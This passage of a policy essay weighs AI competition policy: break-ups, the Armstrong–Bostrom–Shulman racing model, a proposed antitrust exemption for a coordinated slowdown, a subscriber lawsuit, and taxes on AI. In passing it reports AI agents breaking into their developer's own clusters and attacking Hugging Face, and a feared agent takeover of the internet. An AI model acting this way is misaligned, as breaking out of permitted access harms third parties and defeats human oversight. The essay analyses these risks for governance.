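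Other authorities have acted against the same conduct, with mixed results. Truth on the Market's *Act First, Learn Later*, a critical account, reports that Turkey issued a similar order, Italy closed its case in deference to the Commission, and a Brazilian court suspended a daily fine on Meta. The British competition regulator has restricted how Google may use publishers' material in its AI search summaries. *Microsoft set for further crackdown from UK competition watchdog over alleged dominance* (Hale, 2026) reports that in October the regulator was considering whether to give Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let it impose special rules on the company.

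Most activity in the United States consists of investigations. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, published a staff report in January 2025 on partnerships between the largest cloud companies and AI developers (FTC, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) says that by February 2026 the agency had sent demands for information to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors. It was investigating whether Microsoft illegally monopolises business computing with its cloud software and AI products.

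The agency is also investigating frontier developers, but over the dangers of their technology. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that an official confirmed this, and *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) describes the inquiry as a consumer protection matter. Frontier developers also face a private antitrust suit over an alleged agreement to slow down, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

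None of these actions requires a company to sell a business or breaks up a frontier developer. The orders in force govern access and conduct. They may matter a good deal to a start-up that wants to reach WhatsApp's users, but they have little effect on whether anyone can control the next model.

### Whether there is a monopoly to break up

Some scholars deny that these markets are monopolised. Barnett (2026) argues this in detail in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*. (Jonathan Barnett is a law professor at the University of Southern California, not the Barnett who works at MIRI.) He begins with the theory that a company dominant in one market will use its position to take over the next.

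Critics associated with the University of Chicago answered that theory decades ago. Suppose a customer will pay at most $100 for computing and a model together, and competing developers make models for $40 and sell them at cost. A company with a monopoly on computing can already charge $60. If it also takes over the models, it collects $100 but spends $40 making the model, so it is no better off. But Barnett accepts that a company can sometimes use its hold on one market to shut an equally efficient rival out of another, as the American government accused Microsoft of doing to the Netscape browser in the 1990s.

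Barnett argues that the facts about AI don't fit the exception. Microsoft invested heavily in OpenAI and was at first its only cloud provider. That exclusive right became a right of first refusal in January 2025, which ended in October 2025. OpenAI has bought computing from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company, and has licensed its chatbot to Apple. Microsoft has also invested in several of OpenAI's competitors. Barnett thinks these deals let young companies enter a market they could not otherwise have afforded to enter.

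Truth on the Market's *Don’t Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line* likewise calls the industry "less like a coronation than a street fight". *Why the EU's Push to Open WhatsApp to Third-Party AI Assistants* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, adds that AI developers don't need WhatsApp because they can reach customers through business software and their own apps.

Barnett's evidence is good on Microsoft and OpenAI but weaker on the industry as a whole. He reports that ChatGPT had about 75% of the American chatbot market in December 2025, while Microsoft's Copilot had 9.4% and Google's Gemini almost 6%. He interprets this as a newcomer beating much larger companies, but it also means that one company had three quarters of the market. Market leaders in technology have often fallen quickly, though, as he notes Nokia and BlackBerry did.

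The two sides are partly talking about different layers of the AI industry. The Open Markets Institute says that Google, Amazon and Microsoft together hold two thirds of the world's cloud market, and that Nvidia holds 90% of the market for the graphics processors that train most AI. Those figures are compatible with rivalry among model developers. Chips and cloud computing are probably concentrated while the market for models is competitive, at least for now. That favours vertical remedies over horizontal ones even on ordinary economic grounds.

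If the sceptics are right that model developers are competing fiercely, there is less reason to break those companies up, but more reason to think that a race between them is making AI less safe.

### A model of the race

The two-developer model described earlier treats the probability of catastrophe as given. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), developers choose how careful to be, and the number of developers then affects the danger.

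In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. A team's score is *c* − *s*, so every precaution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of how careful the losers were.

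A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. The teams are then in identical positions, so in equilibrium (where no team can do better by changing its choice alone) they all choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Now let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by *ε* for no benefit. That costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

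*s* = *µ*/(*en*).

The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least as large as *en*.

When *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses one fifth, and the chance rises to 80%. A team benefits equally from lowering its safety level in both cases, but the drawback is smaller with five teams, because a team with four rivals will probably lose, and then its own carelessness has no effect.

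Armstrong and colleagues work out two other cases, in which each team knows its own capability or everybody's. With *µ* = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
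| Everybody's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes matters worse because teams can see when they need to take risks. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to compensate. When everybody's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it can be careful without losing only if it has a comfortable lead. This differs from Fudenberg and Koh's finding, mentioned earlier, that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because the teams here choose once and cannot reward a rival for holding back. All they learn from knowing about each other is how close the contest is.

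Adding teams can reduce the danger when *µ* is large, so that skill counts for more than risk-taking, and each team knows only its own capability. With *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the probability of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks in this case and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

A horizontal break-up raises *n*, the number of teams. Some other antimonopoly tools, such as interoperability rules, might lower *e*, the enmity between teams, because a company that can still reach customers after losing the race has less reason to fear losing. When no team knows its own capability or any other team's, only the product of *e* and *n* matters, so going from two teams to five adds no danger if *e* falls from 1 to 0.4. Interoperability rules seem unlikely to lower *e* that much, and they would do nothing about enmity between governments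 or between founders who distrust each other.

Profit does not appear anywhere in the model, so the results would be the same for charities.

The percentages are illustrations, since nobody has measured *µ* or *e* for real developers, and the result depends on strong assumptions. The model assumes that safety always slows development. In the online discussion *AI arms race*, a reader objected that developers need at least some kinds of safety for their systems to work in the real world. OpenAI, for example, paused training after its agents broke into its own clusters. The model also leaves out small accidents from which everyone could learn. And it assumes that an additional team is as strong as the others, whereas a break-up would divide the same researchers and computers among more companies, each of which might take longer to build anything dangerous.

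The model's most important omission for policy is a regulator. If a regulator could enforce a minimum level of safety higher than the teams would choose for themselves, every team would choose exactly that minimum in the version where nobody knows anyone's capability, and the probability of disaster would be the same for two teams as for five. The danger of a break-up therefore depends on whether effective safety rules are already in place.

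### Thin margins in banking

Data from banking bear on the related question of whether companies take bigger risks when competition reduces their profits. In 1990 the economist Michael Keeley studied large American banks, which had lost much of their protection from competition over the preceding decades. Deposit insurance had given banks a reason to gamble, because the insurer would bear much of the loss. But limited competition had made banks valuable to their owners, and Keeley thought that the fear of losing that value if the bank failed had held them back.

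His results fitted this account. Banks with more market power, which he inferred from a high ratio of market value to the book value of their assets, held more capital. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors with their own money at stake considered them safer.

The economists John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló argued in 2005 that banks with market power charge more for loans, which pushes borrowers into riskier ventures and can make the banks less safe. In 2010 David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo built a model in which more competition meant that fewer borrowers defaulted, but also that banks earned less from the loans that were repaid. In their model, the risk of bank failure could first fall and then rise as the number of banks grew.

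The comparison with AI works best for medium-sized disasters. If a company's AI agents disabled a hospital network, the lawsuits might destroy the company. Owners of a profitable company would take more care to prevent that than owners with little to lose. The reasoning fails for a disaster that kills everyone, because the owners would lose everything however thin their profit margins were.

Keeley's banks also differ from AI developers in that they already had their valuable position, while much of what an AI developer hopes to gain lies in the future. The prospect of huge profits gives a developer something to protect, but also a reason to race. To limit risk, banking regulators normally require banks to hold enough capital and let them compete, rather than preserving monopolies. The capital requirement is the equivalent of a minimum *s*.

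### Concentration as a danger

A concentrated industry may be able to stop legislatures from passing safety rules. Narechania and Sitaraman warn that waiting gives AI companies time to entrench themselves politically as well as economically, which makes weak regulation, or none, more likely. AI Now Institute's *Redirecting Europe’s AI Industrial Policy* (2024) describes competition officials who regret doing too little, too late about the largest technology companies and fear the same will happen with AI. If these warnings are right, having fewer developers lowers the risk when there is no regulator but also makes a regulator less likely.

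Nobody has measured which effect is larger. A few large companies are easier to inspect than fifty small ones, and MIRI's proposed halt relies on confining advanced work to a small number of sites. Small companies can also influence politicians by lobbying together. But a company that rents computing to the government, owns a social network and sells the leading model has kinds of influence that a trade association lacks.

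Dependence on a few suppliers is dangerous even if their owners behave well. The Open Markets Institute notes that hospitals, banks and government offices increasingly rely on the same handful of companies, so one successful attack could affect whole societies. A fault in a model that all these institutions used could have the same effect.

Concentration would matter most if somebody solved the technical problem. A company whose systems reliably did what it intended, and did it far better than people could, might gain more power than any antitrust court could later take away. The case for a horizontal break-up would then be strong, and the usual objection, that it would make companies hasty, would be weak because haste would no longer lead to disaster. While the problem remains unsolved, though, a break-up could bring disaster nearer.

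Vertical separation is a safer choice whether the cause of AI risk is profit or technical. It would reduce the political influence of a company like Google or Microsoft without immediately adding a competitor to the AI race. But Keeley's findings suggest one drawback. Google has search and advertising businesses that a serious AI accident could damage, so it has a reason to be cautious. A separate company that owned only the Gemini models would have less to lose, and it would have to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic to survive.

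## An antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown

A horizontal break-up would make AI developers compete harder, but people who blame the race between developers want the companies to slow down together. An agreement to do so could be illegal in the United States, so some of these people have asked for an antitrust exemption, a statute that lets competitors make agreements competition law would otherwise forbid. People who blame profit will regard an exemption as permission to form a cartel, a group of firms that agree not to compete, while those who blame the race will regard the existing law as an obstacle to the most useful step the companies could take.

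### From an open letter to a lawsuit

By June 2026 Anthropic had said publicly that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It thought a pause by one company would only change which company was ahead. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) quotes the company's essay on recursive self-improvement, the process of AI systems designing their own successors.

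In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The letter is useful testimony for the race diagnosis because it comes from inside the companies, but it doesn't distinguish fear of being beaten from fear of losing revenue.

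On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive took up the letter's theme in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He says he changed his mind about slowing down because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet, though this is a guess. He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He argues that an extra year or two spent studying today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

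Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each AI company would admit embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei said some coordination between companies would need government support for legal reasons, and suggested a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations.

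The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI (which makes the chatbot Grok) and Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Sam Altman of OpenAI added that the companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting.

Two senators had been working on an exemption since before the letter appeared. On 13 July, according to the Congressional Record, the Democrat Adam Schiff and the Republican Jim Banks submitted one as an amendment to the defence bill. Congress passes this bill every year, so it is a convenient way to pass proposals that might fail by themselves. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year, but none was in force when Amodei asked for one.

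President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and asked why industry leaders would want rules that he thought would bankrupt them. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions. In October, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the administration dismissed the exemption request as an attempt by established companies to keep newcomers out. Senator Hawley had already told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to it.

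Law360 describes a request for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, whereas Amodei had written about a narrow waiver for conversations. A law that protects a conversation may not protect an agreement that comes out of it.

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. *Buist v. Anthropic* is a proposed class action on behalf of paying subscribers nationwide. The plaintiffs allege that the companies agreed, largely on 12 September, to slow down, and that this would make subscriptions worth less. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's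 remark about a waiver and Altman's reply.

The plaintiffs also appeal to safety. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI could kill everyone if self-serving agreements between for-profit companies controlled it. He and Amodei fear a similar outcome but recommend opposite laws.

### Why an agreed pause may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American competition statute, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. A plaintiff must show that separate firms made an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably. A company that slows down by itself has made no agreement, so it does not break Section 1, even if it hopes others will follow.

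Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. If two developers created a shared test for dangerous abilities, for example, a court could ask whether the test helped customers compare models and whether the developers were using it to exclude smaller firms.

A few kinds of agreement, including price-fixing, are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without considering any justification. Courts usually treat agreements to limit output the same way because selling less tends to raise the price. If all the bakers in a town agree to bake half as many loaves, bread becomes more expensive even if they never discuss its price.

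Felstead warns that a court could treat a coordinated pause as a limit on output, since the companies would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. He cites the Supreme Court's statement of the per se rule in *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case about television rights for college football. But the Court applied the rule of reason in that case, because a sports league cannot exist unless its members agree on some things. AI developers would find it hard to use this argument, since each can sell a chatbot without the others' cooperation.

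Even under the rule of reason, the companies might not be able to defend a slowdown on safety grounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that such competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this defence a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It did not have to decide whether cheap engineering made buildings less safe, because Congress had chosen competition, and an industry that thought competition too dangerous had to persuade Congress to make an exception.

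Developers who agreed to slow down because rivalry was making them careless would be making much the same argument as the engineers. They could instead argue that a pause makes their products better, a benefit that antitrust law recognises. But the law mainly counts benefits to customers, and most of the people a catastrophe would harm are not customers. This externality weakens the legal case for a pause, even though it strengthens the moral one. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards AI because the possible harm is so large and falls on outsiders, though no company can count on that.

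A company that wrongly judged a coordinated slowdown to be legal would face years of litigation and treble damages, which are three times the plaintiffs' loss. Suppose a service has 10 million subscribers and an illegal six-month slowdown makes each subscription worth $2 a month less. The loss would be $120 million and the award $360 million. A frontier developer could survive that, so the threat of damages need not stop a company that is determined to pause, though a reluctant company could cite it as a respectable reason to refuse.

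Antitrust law also applies to non-profits, such as the engineers' society and the college sports association. If charities ran every AI developer and sold access to their models, they too would have trouble agreeing to pause. Antitrust law would therefore remain an obstacle without the profit motive, at least until government bodies did all AI development.

### How a pause would work, and how a court would see it

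Felstead applies this law to a scheme proposed by the AI governance researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, perhaps because it gives usable help with a biological weapon, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. Researchers then investigate the capability and look for ways to make it less dangerous. Work resumes when the models meet safety thresholds that the developers set beforehand.

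Alaga and Schuett describe several versions of a coordinated pause. In the loosest, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. This carries little antitrust risk because nobody has promised anything, but it may also achieve little. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking every developer to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused.

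In a stricter version, the developers sign a formal agreement with one another. This would give each developer much better reason to expect the others to stop, but it would also put their promise to limit output in writing.

In an intermediate version, developers make no promises to each other. Each signs its own contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and decides when they must all pause. Felstead considers this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's product. Courts have found conspiracies behind separate contracts before. In 2010 Apple signed similar contracts with five book publishers, and courts later held that it had helped them conspire to raise e-book prices.

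Felstead's main point is that the features that make a pause work also help prove an illegal agreement. A developer will hesitate to stop unless its rivals have committed themselves, must report failed tests, let someone verify that they have stopped, and face a penalty for cheating. Each of these arrangements would give a plaintiff evidence. Companies could reduce that evidence by relying on a vague understanding, but then they couldn't trust each other. In the two-developer model described earlier, too, restraint is easier to sustain when each developer can see what the other is doing.

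The plaintiffs in *Buist* have plenty of public statements but have not pointed to a contract, an auditor or a penalty. American courts usually dismiss an antitrust complaint that shows only that competitors acted alike, without facts that suggest an agreement. Four executives praised the same proposal on the same day, which hints at an agreement, but each could have decided independently that the proposal was a good idea or good publicity. The companies can argue that much of what they said was a request for legislation, which antitrust law generally protects. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the alleged agreement made their subscriptions worth less, which is hard if no company has slowed down.

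An antitrust suit can discourage cooperation even if it is weak. If a complaint cites a chief executive's essay, the company's lawyers will probably advise saying less to competitors, including about matters as harmless as a shared test.

### What the Schiff–Banks bill would allow

Schiff and Banks also have another bill, S. 5105, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. Its information clause lets competitors exchange information or assistance about AI security risks. Its delay clause, section 3(a)(2), lets them make agreements "delaying or otherwise limiting" the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI. Exempting agreements to limit testing can make sense in a safety bill, since the attack on Hugging Face began in a test.

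The defence-bill amendment was narrower. It protected exchanges of information to coordinate a delay, but it did not mention making agreements. Two companies might therefore have discussed a pause legally but broken the law by agreeing to one.

The bill lists the risks that can justify cooperation. They include help with making weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, theft or dangerous development of AI by hostile states, and systems that people can no longer monitor or shut down. Self-improving AI qualifies if it creates a substantial risk of one of these outcomes, as does AI with serious security weaknesses. Job losses and concentrated power are not on the list, so the exemption would not cover companies that agreed to postpone a model because it would put accountants out of work.

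Before starting a coordinated delay, the companies must send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They do not need that official's approval or a reply. The bill sets no maximum length for a pause and does not require any outside expert to confirm that the danger is real.

The main safeguard is that the agreement must have the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the listed risks, which the bill defines as having no more than an "insubstantial part" devoted to other purposes. Most pauses would also have commercial advantages. A company that postpones a training run saves money for a while, and one that is behind gets time to catch up. A judge could treat these as side effects rather than purposes, but internal messages might make the two hard to tell apart. Amodei writes in his essay that coordinated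 pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He was probably explaining why companies might accept the plan, but a plaintiff's lawyer would quote the phrase as evidence of a commercial purpose.

The companies also bear the burden of proof. The exemption is an affirmative defence, so it does not prevent lawsuits, and defendants must show that they more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose. That is a sensible precaution against sham agreements, since only the companies know why they made the deal. But Felstead's imagined company lawyer would still expect a lawsuit, though with better odds of winning it. The bill partly addresses his worry about state attorneys general, because its definition of antitrust law, borrowed from a 2015 cybersecurity statute, also covers consistent state laws.

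Under another provision, the exemption must not permit price-fixing, market-sharing, boycotts or exchanges of price information, but this limit applies only to the information clause. The drafters may have feared that a ban on market-sharing would undo the delay clause, since companies that agree on who holds back which product are close to dividing a market. The omission is still risky. Suppose one company agrees to delay its biology model if another delays its cybersecurity model. Both models might be dangerous, but each company would also be leaving a market to the other. The exclusive-purpose test would then be the only safeguard against an ordinary division of the market. The drafters could fix this by banning price agreements in both clauses and allowing a delay only for models that pose the same risk.

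The secrecy provisions would make abuse harder to discover. The Justice Department could use a notice only to decide whether to go to court and in the resulting case, and would have to withhold it from the public. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a notice might describe how a model could help someone make a weapon. But the bill preserves private citizens' right to sue over agreements that fall outside the exemption, and they could hardly use that right without knowing an agreement existed. Publishing the companies' names and the length of the delay would solve most of this problem without revealing how to make a weapon.

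Finally, the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction ordering the companies to stop. The exemption would not protect them from an injunction if they failed to prove their good faith and exclusive purpose, or if the Attorney General showed that the agreement was reasonably likely to increase the listed risks overall. Those risks include dangerous AI development by hostile states, so an administration that wanted to beat China could argue that any American slowdown would increase the overall risk. It would have to convince a judge, but the prospect of that argument might deter companies from agreeing to slow down.

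The bill would change only American law. The European Union has its own ban on agreements between competitors, so companies that sell AI there would also need to satisfy the European Commission.

If the race diagnosis is correct, the bill would remove a real obstacle, though it would not make any company sign an agreement. The usefulness of the extra time would depend on whether the technical problem can be solved in a year or two, as Amodei hopes, or would take several generations, as MIRI fears. If the danger comes mainly from profit and the technical problem is minor, a slowdown would do little for safety, and the largest AI companies would have a confidential way to agree on when to release products. Customers would wait longer for better models, and the companies could put off expensive investments without fear of losing business to one another.

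### Whether the request is a trick

Some opponents think the companies are insincere. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a "ruse". But they do not reject all safety talks, and propose a way to structure them until better leadership arrives in Washington. This is more helpful than simple refusal because it separates whether companies should cooperate from whether they should be exempt from antitrust law to do so.

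Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives push companies towards recklessness, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed that everybody slow down. A company in the lead has more to gain from a freeze than one that is behind.

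That is a good reason not to let the company judge its own agreement, but it does not show that the agreement would be harmful. Amodei may want to protect his company's lead and also be right about the danger. Altman's support is some evidence that the proposal is not just a way for the leader to stay ahead, since Karpf describes OpenAI as losing to Anthropic, and a losing company would have less reason to keep the current ranking. But OpenAI could still benefit from a slowdown if the race is costing it too much. The companies' motives are hard to determine from outside, and a well-written law should not depend on them.

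The administration's objection concerns new companies. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had accused Amodei in August of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Slow permission procedures can protect large companies, which can withstand the delay. Fortune (2026) reports that in the same dispute Amodei said Silicon Valley libertarians tend to see all regulation as leading to regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. He thought this too simple and said the result depends on what the regulation contains. He added that Anthropic tries to support rules that slow the frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, and that many of the rules it has favoured exempt companies below a certain revenue.

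His reply works fairly well for an agreement among the leaders alone. If only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google slowed down, other developers would have time to catch up, so the agreement would do little to protect the leaders' position or to improve safety. Anthropic warned that letting the least cautious developers catch up during a slowdown could leave everyone less safe. To reduce the danger for long, the leaders would need rules that also bound other developers, and those rules would protect the leaders' position.

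Ferguson's suspicion of companies that want both regulation and an exemption is therefore harder to answer than the complaint about the exemption alone, because a cartel would want for profit the same two things that Anthropic may need for safety. Legislators could make the combination less attractive to a cartel by requiring the leading companies to stop first and binding newcomers only when their models became as capable as the leaders' models.

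### Guidance, or a duty to stop

Much cooperation may need no exemption. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have several legal routes to joint safety work, with different degrees of protection and oversight. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states in advance whether the department intends to challenge a plan. Another route is a statute that reduces the damages companies can owe over a joint research project if they have notified the government of it. This would suit a shared laboratory for studying misalignment but not a slowdown, because the statute generally excludes agreements that restrict the members' other research.

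New guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC could help with the rest. In Lawfare, Felstead proposed guidance that the agencies would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. He later suggested that the guidance should also explain when a pause could receive the same treatment. In February 2026, the agencies opened an inquiry into collaborations between competitors. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, welcomed the inquiry and said that the main question about any collaboration should be whether it is likely to hurt consumers, giving restricted output as its first example of such harm. Guidance that followed this approach would reassure companies that wanted to share test results, but not those that wanted to stop training.

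Guidance also binds only the agencies that issue it. States could still sue, and so could private plaintiffs, as the four subscribers did in *Buist*. Felstead's longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that the mere risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter useful cooperation. An agency whose leader doubts the companies' sincerity seems unlikely to do much to reduce that risk.

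The question was still open at the end of 2026. On 17 November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law already allowed agreements to slow down or whether they needed special protection. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. If S. 5105 does not pass before the present Congress ends, its sponsors would have to introduce it again. A Democratic majority may be more willing to regulate AI, but many Democrats are suspicious of monopolies, and the President could veto any bill they passed. In November, Amodei moved on to asking for a legal limit on the speed of self-improvement.

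Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a statute requiring frontier developers to stop when their models cross specified capability thresholds, though he considers it the least likely in the near term. A company that stops because the law requires it to has not conspired with anyone, so the antitrust problem largely disappears. The statute would also bind developers that would never have joined a voluntary agreement. And companies would not need to discuss their release plans privately, which should make the statute more acceptable to people who fear a cartel.

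An agreement's one advantage over a statute would be speed. If engineers discovered a dangerous ability on Monday, companies with an agreement could stop by Friday, whereas a legislature has to define its thresholds long before it knows what the next model will do. Congress could narrow this gap by letting a regulator order a short emergency pause and justify it to a court afterward.

Anthropic has said that any credible pause has to specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides. Legislators writing a statute would have to settle these points in public, where the companies' critics and competitors could object. S. 5105 would instead let the companies settle them privately and describe the result in a notice that the public could not read.

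## Taxes on AI profits, revenue and tokens

A tax doesn't require competitors to agree, so it avoids the antitrust problems of a coordinated slowdown. But few politicians who want to tax AI are trying to slow its development. Most want to raise money for people who lose their jobs, or to give the public a share of the gains.

### A pledge made before the money arrives

The idea of claiming AI's largest profits for the public before anyone has earned them goes back to *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019). It proposed that AI companies voluntarily sign a binding promise to give away part of any profits so large that only an economically transformative breakthrough could produce them. Companies should find this easier to sign early, while such profits still look unlikely.

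The donations would rise in brackets, as income tax does, with each bracket set as a share of gross world product, the output of the whole world economy. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on those between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on those between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. World output is now well over $100 trillion a year, so a company with profits below $100 billion would owe nothing. In the paper's example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in a year when world output is $268 trillion. It owes 1% of $2.41 trillion and 20% of $2.32 trillion, or about $488 billion.

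O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the money to help people who lose their jobs to automation, reduce inequality and keep societies stable. They accepted that a tax might be better. But a company can sign a pledge without waiting for a political majority, and its donations can go to any country, whereas most tax revenue stays in the country that collects it. They also conceded that careful drafting could not stop a company determined to break its pledge.

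### What the sponsors of 2026 want to tax

In August 2026 three Democrats in the House of Representatives, Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act. Language models process text in small pieces called tokens, and developers usually charge business customers by the token. According to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026), the bill would make a large AI company pay the greater of 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of its revenue from AI services. Those rates apply while unemployment is 5% or less, and they increase as unemployment rises above that level. The money would pay for new jobs in building, infrastructure, and the care of children and the elderly, according to Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). A company that uses a freely downloadable model to cut its wage bill would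 pay the tax itself.

In an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, Casar said that using two measures stops companies from escaping the tax by redefining a token. Revenue will usually determine the tax because its rate is higher. Tokens determine it only when they are worth more than one and a half times the company's revenue. For example, a company that processes tokens worth $1 billion but takes in only $500 million because it gives many away would owe $20 million based on its tokens, rather than $15 million based on its revenue.

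PRIA's summary of the bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, says the token measure covers tokens processed. If that includes tokens a developer processes for itself, the tax would also apply to the automated AI research that worries Amodei, though a 2% charge would do little to discourage it.

In *Why We Need to Tax AI*, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) proposes taxing the energy that data centres use. She gives no rate but says that bigger data centres should pay more, and that the revenue could support health care, education and unemployment insurance. She treats AI's worst-case harms, such as cyber attacks, as a separate matter for regulation. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, reports that a related bill from Representative Andrea Salinas would charge one cent per kilowatt-hour, and that Salinas expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year. That is about a quarter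 of 1% of the roughly $700 billion that the largest cloud companies are spending on data centres this year.

That spending figure comes from Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), which sets out Senator Ron Wyden's plan. Wyden would end several tax breaks for new data centres, including the immediate deduction of the full cost of equipment. He would also tax the operators' gross receipts, meaning their revenue before subtracting costs, at a low single-digit rate. He would prioritise using the money to help people whom AI harms economically.

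Companies such as Google run their own AI in their own data centres, so they have no customer receipts to tax. Under the plan, the government would set a minimum taxable amount for the largest operators and users, equal to the data centre's costs plus a profit margin. If the costs were $1 billion and the margin 20%, the company would pay tax on at least $1.2 billion. Without this rule, the tax would favour companies that own both a cloud business and a model over rivals that rent their computing, which is the advantage antimonopoly campaigners want to remove.

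Senator Sanders would instead collect a one-off tax in company shares, which would change who owns the developers.

Warren says her tax would let America "stay competitive in the AI race", and Wyden's staff say their plan would not threaten American leadership in AI. If they are right, neither tax would do much to slow the race. Casar (2026), in *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, does welcome slower adoption, calling it "a feature as much as a bug", but his reason is that workers would have more time to adapt. He lists protection against out-of-control AI as a separate need.

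### A profit tax and a charge on risk

A tax could still make AI safer even if its sponsors didn't intend it to. Suppose a company could release a new model now and earn $100 million, with a 2% chance of disaster. If it delayed the release to do more safety work, it would earn $90 million, with a 1% chance. A disaster would cost the company $500 million and everyone else $9.5 billion.

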